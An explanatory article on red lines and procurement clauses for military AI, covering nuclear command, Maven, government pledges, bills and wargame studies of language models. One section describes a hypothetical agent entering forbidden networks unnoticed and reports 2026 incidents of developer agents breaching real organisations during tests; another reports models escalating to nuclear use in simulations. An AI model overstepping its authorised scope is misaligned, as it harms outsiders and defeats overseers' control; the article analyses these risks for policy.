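# Red lines and procurement clauses for military AI with global catastrophic risk

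## Red lines, procurement and how a military buys AI

Red lines for military artificial intelligence (AI) are limits that apply in all circumstances to what armed forces may do with AI or what an AI system may do by itself. The most serious reason for drawing them is global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that seriously harms people on a global scale, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. AI could contribute to that risk through its use in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures used to warn of an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists NC3 among the operations where militaries may be introducing AI.

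A limit that diplomats or executives announce has no effect on military software until someone writes it into the terms on which the military buys and runs the software. Procurement is the process in which a military decides what it needs, specifies it, chooses a supplier, signs a contract, and tests and accepts the product. A procurement clause is a term in a tender or contract that requires the supplier or the buyer to do, prove or refrain from something.

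### What counts as a red line

More than 300 public figures have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments launched during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. The appeal defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its examples include handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system and using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. Human control here means a person's practical ability to understand, approve, supervise and stop what a system does. US policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

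A red line applies under any circumstances, which distinguishes it from a conditional permission. The wording alone can mislead, because "never without a general's approval" means the same thing as "allowed only with a general's approval". A better test is whether anyone has the power to waive the rule. If a minister can sign an exception, the rule is a conditional permission, however strict the conditions are.

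*AI red lines*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2025, distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviours by the system itself, which can occur even when a person has asked for something legitimate. States mostly police uses by penalising them afterwards, but for behaviours they can also set design requirements beforehand. The paper wants every red line to be clear enough to measure, obviously justified and the same everywhere, and concedes that some of its own candidates fall short. Its line against AI physically attacking humans, for instance, might exempt regulated military applications that comply with the laws of war. A military buyer therefore cannot simply copy a general list of red lines into a contract.

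Journalists and campaigners also use the term for limits that a company sets on its own products. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) applies it to limits set by the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rejected those limits in February 2026. In the strict sense a red line needs agreement, so a supplier's limit becomes one only when the buyer accepts it.

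### Three limits on one targeting tool

Three different rules could apply to software that searches drone video and recommends targets to an officer, and public debate about military AI often fails to distinguish them.

A ban on a use applies to people, for example "No unit may use this tool to select targets among another state's nuclear forces." A commander who orders that use breaks the ban, even if the software works perfectly. The proof of a violation is in the orders and logs.

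A performance requirement states how well the product must work. For example, it might require a tool to label tanks correctly in at least 95 per cent of test images in sunshine, rain and snow. The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions (place, targets, weather, data, opponent) in which the tested performance is claimed to hold. Engineers produce the evidence for that claim through testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). According to the Brennan Center, the algorithms of Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting programme, reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 per cent of the time in good weather in 2024, but only 30 per cent in snow. A single average over both conditions would have hidden that drop. The figures are old and second-hand, and the system has changed since.

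A contractual duty binds one of the parties to the contract. The supplier might have to give notice before changing the model, rerun the snow test and hand over the results, while the buyer might have to keep the logs switched on. A supplier that ships an unannounced update breaches its duty to give notice, even if the update improves the tool and nobody misuses it.

Meeting one kind of rule does not show that the others are met. A supplier that reaches 95 per cent, for example, has promised nothing about whom the officer attacks. But a contract can turn one kind of rule into another. If the supplier writes the ban on nuclear targets into its terms and the buyer signs, the buyer has a contractual duty to the supplier to observe the ban. An "any lawful use" term does the opposite by letting the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier.

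### Where a limit can enter a purchase

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report by Goussac and Boulanin (2026), divides a typical purchase into six phases. The military assesses its operational need, specifies technical requirements, explores suppliers and invites tenders, evaluates and selects bids, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result.

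A ban on a use belongs in the assessment of operational need, because that is when the military decides what the tool is for. Officers who decide that it is only for finding armoured vehicles have no reason to pay for capabilities beyond that. They can also conclude that they do not need AI at all, a possibility that Goussac and Boulanin want every buyer to consider.

During technical specification, the buyer turns aims into performance requirements, which SIPRI's report says should be testable and fit for a contract before the tender goes out. The buyer can also make part of a ban a design feature. For example, the specification could require that the tool not display a recommendation for any site on a protected list, so that compliance no longer depends on the officer alone.

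The tender sets out what suppliers must prove. *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), written by Anke Allenhöfer for the Lieber Institute, proposes two kinds of criteria. Compliance with the law of armed conflict, broken down into verifiable checks, would be mandatory, and a product that failed would be excluded. Explainability, traceability, robustness and auditability would earn extra points. Allenhöfer is counsel at a defence technology company, and firms that have already invested in these qualities would gain from the scheme. The distinction is still useful for red lines, which must be mandatory criteria because a bidder could offset a poor score on them with a low price.

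During evaluation and selection, the buyer compares the supplier's claims with its own tests, if it has the staff and data to run any. The buyer and supplier also negotiate in this phase, so they can add or remove limits. The supplier may bring its own terms, as Anthropic did.

The contract sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. On delivery, the buyer runs an acceptance test to check whether the system meets the performance requirements. Allenhöfer wants the contract to oblige manufacturers to cooperate in repeated weapons reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon could lawfully be used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews of the states that have joined the Protocol.

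The closing review can show that a unit broke a ban or that accuracy has fallen. By then it is too late to create a right missing from the contract, but the findings can shape the next purchase.

One policy can enter at several of these points. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October 2026 with three templates. The office that needs the product uses the first to select its transparency requirements, and the other two provide wording for the solicitation and the contract. The templates concern a White House demand that language models be truthful and politically neutral. That demand has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the memo shows that the Pentagon can write a contested principle into standard purchasing documents when the administration makes compliance mandatory.

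### Autonomous weapons, decision support and general-purpose models

Which limits make sense depends on the product. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Ukraine uses drones that carry out part of an attack autonomously, because Russian jamming can cut the link to the pilot. Once the link is lost, nobody can correct the drone, so any limit has to take effect beforehand, in the design, the testing and the decision to launch.

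A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision, which a person then makes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) places the Maven Smart System in this class. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the system is used. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark each with a yellow box. Analysts validate the labels. The software ranks the forces that could strike. The user compares them by time, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect on the same screen.

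A person decides at each of those steps, but the pace affects how meaningful those decisions are. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about forty an hour. It also asserts that the speed does not reduce rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about productivity. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. CSIS does not give error rates or say how long anyone looked at each target. A rule that only requires a person's approval would be satisfied whether that person checked the target carefully or approved it by reflex.

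General-purpose models are large AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, built for many tasks and sold to militaries as well as civilians. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to bring the AI tools of SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection onto its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Valinsky, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, 2026). A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against, because the same product can summarise a supply report and propose courses of action against an enemy brigade.

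The three products are also linked. Maven's language functions run through a platform made by Palantir, the software company that integrates the system, and that platform relied on Claude. Limits on the general-purpose model therefore also limited the decision-support system. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk limited it too, because such a designation excludes a supplier's products from defence systems and from contractors' defence work. The designation was still in dispute in October 2026, when former officials asked a federal appeals court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

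### Why AI strains a process built for hardware

The six-phase cycle was developed for ships and aircraft. Goussac and Boulanin cite the F-35 fighter, which US planners conceived in the mid-1990s and the air force first received in 2011. An acceptance test suits such an aircraft because, apart from refits, it stays the same after it passes. It also gives the same result from the same inputs under the same conditions. But engineers struggle to apply formal proofs of reliability to machine learning, and trials reveal only some of the ways a system can fail.

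Software also changes after delivery. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors. Any test that takes longer than 30 days will certify a model the military already wants to replace. Newer suppliers say that getting onto secret and top-secret networks now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or more, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, citing Reuters. Their account doesn't specify whether the checks became quicker or fewer.

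A military buyer also has less influence over commercial AI. Allenhöfer's case for procurement depends on reaching engineers before they choose the architecture and training data. A ministry can do this when it commissions a targeting tool, but the developer of a general-purpose model has usually made those choices for a mass market before any officer drafts a requirement.

AI can also be hard to find in what a military buys, because it is typically a component. One weapon may contain several AI components, for sensor fusion, pattern recognition or navigation. AI can arrive with a new vehicle, in an upgrade to an old one, or as software that many systems share, and the firm that signs the contract may not have built it. An attachment to the October memo notes that contractors closer to a language model's original developer can generally supply more information about it. The uses of a system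 can also change over time. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands use Maven and that the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgeting. Evidence from one of those jobs is of little use for predicting performance in another.

Goussac and Boulanin add that the six phases often overlap and repeat for software and AI. A limit written only into the original specification can be lost when the phases repeat, unless someone carries it forward.

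### Fast delivery against legal and policy commitments

According to SIPRI's report, procurement gives forces the capability they want and is also one way states carry out their legal obligations and policy commitments. The tests and approvals used to meet those obligations and commitments can delay the capability, and governments under pressure may cut them.

Recent procurement reforms mostly aim for speed. Britain has capped equipment programmes at five years and digital ones at three. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online marketplace of more than 1,000 products, which reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, though few details of the review are public. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon maintains that Replicator operates within its existing policies, including Directive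 3000.09, which requires realistic testing and senior approval for autonomous weapons. Goussac and Boulanin could not establish from public documents how those requirements fit Replicator's shorter timetable.

They nonetheless deny that militaries must choose between speed and responsibility. They argue that closer talks with suppliers could show early on that a stated need is poorly founded, and that repeated rounds of development could give each decision a named owner. That is plausible, but none of their evidence includes an example of a military that became both faster and more careful. The evidence comes from documents, interviews, a closed workshop and three national cases that they do not present as representative.

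### From danger to enforcement

The targeting tool illustrates the steps between adopting a limit and enforcing it. Suppose the tool recommends striking a radar that is also part of an opponent's nuclear warning network, and the opponent takes the strike as the start of a nuclear attack. To prevent this, a government prohibits using the tool against NC3 sites. Engineers need a more exact requirement, so the specification requires the software never to recommend a site on a protected list, even when the images are poor or the user rephrases the request. Testers then try to make the software fail under the full range of conditions it is meant to operate in. A contract clause requires the supplier to repeat the test after every update and gives the buyer the right to inspect the results. If the supplier skips the test or the tool fails it, the buyer can refuse the update, withhold payment or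 go to court, provided that the law governing the contract allows it and the buyer is willing to do without a tool its commanders want.

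## How military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe

A military AI tool could help start a catastrophe through a strike on a nuclear warning radar, for example. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) examines two wider scenarios: swarms of lethal autonomous weapons, and the use of AI in, around or against nuclear forces. Under its definition, an event is a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. The one-million threshold is a working choice that draws on an earlier definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who thought that 10,000 deaths might be too few and that 10 million would be enough.

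A nuclear war could far exceed that threshold. The US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. Some climate scientists calculate that even 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas would put enough smoke into the atmosphere to cripple farming worldwide, though others dispute their models. AI could therefore contribute to a global catastrophe just by making nuclear war more likely, whereas a drone swarm would have to cause the deaths directly.

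### Swarms of autonomous weapons

To cause a global catastrophe with a drone swarm, a state or armed group would have to obtain a huge number of autonomous drones, bring them within range of several cities, overwhelm the defences, and keep attacking until more than a million people had died. Maas and colleagues doubt that anyone could do all of this in the near term.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has suggested that a small killer drone might cost as little as $100. If half of the drones hit, causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million, or $40 million if delivery doubles the cost. A Minuteman III nuclear missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million and could kill far more people. But at the same rate, a million drone casualties would cost $400 million, which a large military could afford, so cost alone is a weak barrier to attacks on this scale.

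Production is a stronger constraint, since the attack would need two million working drones. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that buyers worldwide would acquire about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. They concede that the consumer market, with about five million sales in 2020, could supply an attack on this scale if all its factories switched to weapons. The Janes forecast also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to what drone factories can produce now.

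Drone swarms also face physical and political obstacles. The smallest drones are cheap but have little power, range or room for explosives, while the supply of explosives limits the use of larger ones. A terrorist group would struggle to hide preparations on this scale. Most states that could manage such preparations already have more destructive weapons, but one attraction of swarms for the rest is that they need no fissile material.

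Most of these objections do not apply to two cases. A few drones could spread a chemical or biological agent, and the death toll would then depend on the agent. A government could also use swarms against its own population for repression or genocide, facing weak defences and no time limit. Maas and colleagues say both cases need more research. A red line against both would have to cover what the drones carry and whom they attack, because a limit on the number of drones would miss the first case.

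### Six routes through nuclear forces

Maas and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the more serious scenario. They distinguish intentional escalation, in which a government expects to gain from striking, from three kinds of war that neither side planned. Inadvertent escalation results from wrong information. Accidental escalation results from a combination of human and machine failures, without a properly informed decision to launch. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes a nuclear war between two others. AI could contribute to these kinds of escalation in six ways.

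The most direct route to catastrophe is letting software authorise a nuclear launch or choose the targets. A sensor could falsely detect an attack, and the software could order a launch before anyone checked. The Soviet Union came close to building such a system with Perimeter, which officers could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the arsenal semi-automatically, with a small number of human operators still involved.

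AI could also speed up fighting, leaving leaders less time to find out whether a warning is genuine. Even if the technology doesn't work, a government that believes its opponent has a very fast system may rush its own decisions.

A third route is through systems outside NC3 that NC3 depends on, such as the electricity grid, intelligence databases and the vehicles that carry warheads. An AI fault in one of these could cut power to a command post or give analysts false information, even in a country that has kept AI out of its nuclear forces. The radar example also fits this route, because a conventional targeting tool causes the damage.

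Disinformation is a fourth way military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. Someone with good enough AI tools, such as a third party that wants a war, could fabricate evidence that one nuclear power is preparing to attack another. The deceived power might act before its analysts exposed the fake.

The fifth is an AI-assisted cyberattack on NC3. Many command networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An intruder who only wants to disrupt conventional forces may lead the defender to believe that someone is disabling its nuclear deterrent, and the defender may not be able to identify the intruder in time.

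The last route could lead to catastrophe without any malfunction or misunderstanding. If cheap autonomous vessels could track the submarines that carry a state's nuclear missiles, that state would fear losing its ability to retaliate and would have a reason to fire early in a crisis. Its opponent would also be more tempted to strike first.

A rule that a human must authorise every launch blocks the first of these routes but does little about the others, in which a person may well give the order, but with worse information, less time or a stronger motive. Maas and colleagues call the routes hypothetical and do not estimate their probabilities.

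### Crises that move faster than people can judge

Time pressure is a problem well beyond nuclear command. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, describes how ordinary military competition could create it. One side adopts decision-support systems to react faster, and its rival does the same to keep up. Commanders on both sides start to rely on the software's recommendations because a detailed analysis would take too long. In a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders may then authorise a response in advance, before they understand what has happened. Garcia adds that AI could increase false alarms in early warning, where real attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector's alarms would mostly be false.

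Garcia's argument is about incentives and includes no measurements of decision times. The pace of US targeting in the war with Iran makes the early steps plausible, but the later ones are less certain. Software that cuts an analysis from twenty minutes to one could give a commander nineteen more minutes to think, if the military reserves the time for that. Doctrine and orders determine whether it does, so a limit on this path would have to protect a minimum time for human review.

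### Agents that act outside their authorised scope

An AI agent is a model that can take actions with software tools, often over many steps, to reach a goal. Suppose a military tells one to map an opponent's computer networks but forbids it to enter them. The agent enters one anyway because this gives a more complete map, and its operators don't notice. The network turns out to support the opponent's system for warning of nuclear attack. The opponent sees an intrusion by a foreign military and cannot tell that nobody ordered it.

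The first part of that story has civilian precedents. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July 2026 test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic also disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

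These incidents show that agents from two leading developers can harm outsiders during a task, and that the developers' own containment can fail. They matter to militaries because the Pentagon buys general-purpose models from the same industry. But they happened during hacking tests, in which the agents' task was to attack something, and Anthropic's misconfiguration, a human mistake, may have put real targets within the models' reach. No weapon or military network was involved. The incidents do not show how often an agent with narrower permissions would do the same, and they provide no evidence about how a foreign government would respond.

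### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to measure one link in these paths directly by giving language models the role of a national leader or adviser. Two experiments from 2024 began this work, using models that developers have since replaced. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries and found that most models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options.

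Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much longer contest at King's College London between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led opposing nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player learned that it was an accident.

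At least one side made nuclear signals, such as alerts and shows of force, in every game. The more serious steps were less common:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with each model playing 14 games, so 7 per cent is a single game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

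GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Across 268 nuclear moves, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

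*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested models at a larger scale but in less depth. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and produced 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and how the text framed the danger. Eight models from US and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, for 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

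Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the models recommended threatening it far more often. The combined share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM. Across models, this share averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. A model's five runs all agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent they were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options.

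The two sets of results look contradictory because they count different things. Payne counts games, and a twenty-turn game gives a model twenty chances to cross the nuclear threshold against an opponent that is also escalating. Jensen and colleagues count single answers to a crisis scenario that does not change. Neither number is the probability that a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

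Results from such simulations may not carry over to real behaviour. Payne's games had winners, and his instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the recklessness may be role-play. The multiple-choice format used by Jensen and colleagues leaves out much of what advisers do, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models picked it in 12 of 64 responses. They tested only in English, although earlier work found that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese. They also tested models without the instructions, documents and tools that a military product adds.

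The two experiments also did not put the same scenarios to human experts, so they cannot show that the models are more aggressive than the officers they would advise. More importantly, neither tested how people respond to the advice. A commander might ignore a model's recommendation to make a nuclear threat, or might follow it because the rationale was fluent. The experiments do give a buyer reason to distrust a single demonstration, since the same model can give a different answer on the next run or under a deadline.

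### Whether talk of catastrophe has lowered safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that warnings about existential risk have themselves made military AI less safe. They start with how engineers dealt with nuclear technology during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who pioneered risk analysis, separated the expert's job of estimating a danger from society's job of deciding how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have agreed no such limit for AI. Without one, the paper argues, AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own limits and changed the meaning of established terms. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism".

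One of those terms is the safety case, which in traditional engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. AI developers have applied the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without quantifying them or defining catastrophe. An official who sees the term may assume that the developer has met the engineering standard and approve the system. Fear of losing an AI race to China adds pressure to accept weak evidence. Meanwhile, the critics argue, ordinary failures go uncorrected. They cite the Israeli military's use of language models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls for targeting in Gaza, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly.

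Khlaaf and Myers West document the change in vocabulary well, using the companies' own frameworks. They have less evidence of its effect on purchases. Their main US example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that they say tested general capabilities instead of starting from military safety standards. They don't show that fear of existential risk led to that choice, and a wish to field new technology quickly would also explain it.

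Concern about catastrophe also does not have to weaken ordinary engineering. Maas and colleagues focus on global catastrophic risk, but they recommend much of what the critics want. They call for research into whether military AI is robust, explainable and hard to deceive, and for work with the defence industry on red lines and clearer procurement. Disagreement remains over agents. Khlaaf and Myers West consider claims about models acting autonomously against their developers' wishes too speculative for a safety assessment. The breaches of 2026, which happened after they wrote, make that position harder to defend. But a badly configured test is the kind of failure that traditional safety engineering exists to prevent, so the breaches also support the critics' remedy.

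### The paths in order of evidence

The paths below are ordered from strongest to weakest evidence, not by how likely or dangerous they are.

1. AI errors in the warning, intelligence and decision-support systems around nuclear forces. Close calls during the Cold War show that faulty equipment and human error can bring nuclear forces towards use, and militaries already rely on AI for intelligence and targeting. No public case shows AI causing a nuclear alert.
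2. Crises that outrun human judgement. The pace of AI-assisted targeting is on record, and deadlines made one model far more aggressive in Payne's games. How a head of government would behave under the same pressure is unknown.
3. Agents acting outside their scope. The opening step has happened in civilian tests. Everything after it, from the military network to the foreign retaliation, is conjecture.
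4. Cyberattacks on NC3, disinformation and the tracking of submarines. The case for these rests mostly on deterrence theory, although the 2026 breaches lend some support to the first.
5. Automated launch. Perimeter shows that a state could want something close to it, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control, as Jensen and colleagues note.
6. Swarms that kill a million people by themselves. The published estimates mostly count against this happening soon, but their production figures are old enough that a new calculation could move it up the list.

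## Keeping AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons

The red line with the widest declared support is that a human, not an AI system, must decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The United States, Britain, France and China have each made a commitment of this kind. But the decision to launch comes after several other judgements, and AI can influence all of them. Which AI systems a commitment stops a military from buying depends on which of those judgements it covers.

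### Five functions of nuclear command

NC3 has five functions, illustrated here with the US system. The first is early warning. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, radars track the missiles, and operators judge whether the signals are real. AI could distinguish missile plumes from fires, civilian rockets and reflected sunlight, or combine data from several kinds of sensor.

The second function is assessment and advice. Senior officers discuss what a warning means and explain the options to the president. A language model could summarise intelligence about the opponent, estimate the chance that the warning is false, or recommend a response.

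Staff do most target planning in peacetime, when they match weapons to targets and prepare the plans a president would choose from. Software could find mobile launchers in satellite images, propose a warhead for each target, and rewrite a plan within minutes during a crisis.

The fourth function is giving the order. The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity to a command centre. AI would take over this function only if a government let software make the choice, perhaps when its leaders could not be reached.

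The last steps are transmission and execution. The command centre encodes the order and sends it to crews, who authenticate it and then launch the weapons. AI could route the order around damaged links, authenticate it, or replace the crews.

### What governments have promised

The earliest promises, from 2022, are among the broadest. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that summer. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), takes note of the French and British policy of keeping people involved in, and in control of, every action "critical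 to informing and executing" such decisions.

The word "informing" extends these promises to early warning and advice but does not keep AI out of either, because a person can be involved in a process that software dominates. The statements are also declarations of policy, so no court can enforce them, and a later government can replace them by issuing a new document.

The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024 is narrower. The two presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is political, not a treaty, and does not mention warning, advice or execution. It matters mainly because China joined it. Neither government defined "human control" or "the decision", and their AI dialogue of autumn 2026 would be an obvious place to do so. It is unclear whether either has raised the matter there.

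Congress put a related principle into the US defence act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024 (Biden 2024, *Statement from President Joe Biden on H.R. 5009*). Section 1638, archived by AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy covers the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

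Section 1638 therefore covers the last two functions but not the information on which a president decides. It is part of a statute, but it contains no prohibition, funding limit or penalty. An official who bought a system that weakened these safeguards would go against national policy but would not commit an offence under the section.

In a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without binding force, the same section also welcomes the use of AI to make communications and early warning networks more secure, make planning more efficient, and improve modelling of the nuclear stockpile. The advocacy group Encode helped develop the provision, and the group's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while ensuring that final authorisation stays under human control. The section does allow AI in early warning, in that nothing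 in it forbids such use, but Congress mentioned only the security of the warning networks, not the use of AI to judge whether a signal is a missile. The claim that the provision ensures human control is too strong, because the policy mainly sets out what "should" happen.

The UN resolution has the widest scope. It "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell relevant forums how they carry out those policies. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is a non-binding recommendation.

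The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that voted against: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained.

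France, Britain and the United States thus voted against a text that takes note of their own pledges, but they have not necessarily abandoned those pledges. They may have objected to the resolution's starting point, the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States also objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it risked "creating a global governance regime". That remark was not about the nuclear text, though the same objection could apply to it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

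Russia voted against all three of that day's resolutions on military AI: the nuclear one, the companion text and one on autonomous weapons. Other states therefore cannot cite the nuclear resolution as a Russian commitment, though they can still cite the 2024 sentence as a Chinese one. Russia's votes do not show that it plans to automate a launch. RSIS sees some value in the nuclear resolution as a platform for further talks, and the Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session.

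### The Senate's prohibition and Gillibrand's targeting ban

A bill in the US Senate would go further than any of these statements. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June 2026. The draft would categorically prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The clause is part of a longer set of rules on human judgement in the use of force.

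Four members of Congress from both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. AIP's tracking page for the House bill, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the bill's purpose as barring federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system "not subject to meaningful human control". The committee's phrase doesn't include this qualification, under which a government could have argued that it complied because its system was under such control.

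The clause is ambiguous. It could mean only that AI must not make the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that nobody may use AI in reaching that decision, which would also exclude a model that recommends a launch to the president. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the clause as essentially a ban on launching nuclear weapons with AI, which is closer to the narrower reading. A Pentagon lawyer who wanted to approve an advisory tool would probably argue for that reading too.

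Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June, would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or to execute a launch or detonation. The committee's text has no targeting ban. Gillibrand's ban would rule out software that assigns warheads to targets, including the kind of planning tool that Congress welcomed in 2024 as a way to reduce collateral damage. It is less clear whether it would stop an image-recognition tool from locating a missile silo that a planner later adds to the target list.

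The committee's clause covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't explicitly cover the steps that carry it out. Gillibrand's ban covers targeting and execution but doesn't name the decision that comes between them. Another part of her bill partly fills that gap with a departmental policy that AI may not replace accountable human judgement in decisions about force.

Her bill would also create a category of "high-consequence" applications that need written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The official would first have to ensure, as appropriate to the application, that the Pentagon had completed realistic tests and a legal review, documented how the system could fail, and prepared for it to fail. The definition of the category mentions any use relating to NC3. But the list of uses that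 the secretary of defence must designate names only nuclear target selection and launch, so AI in early warning might not need approval unless the secretary added it.

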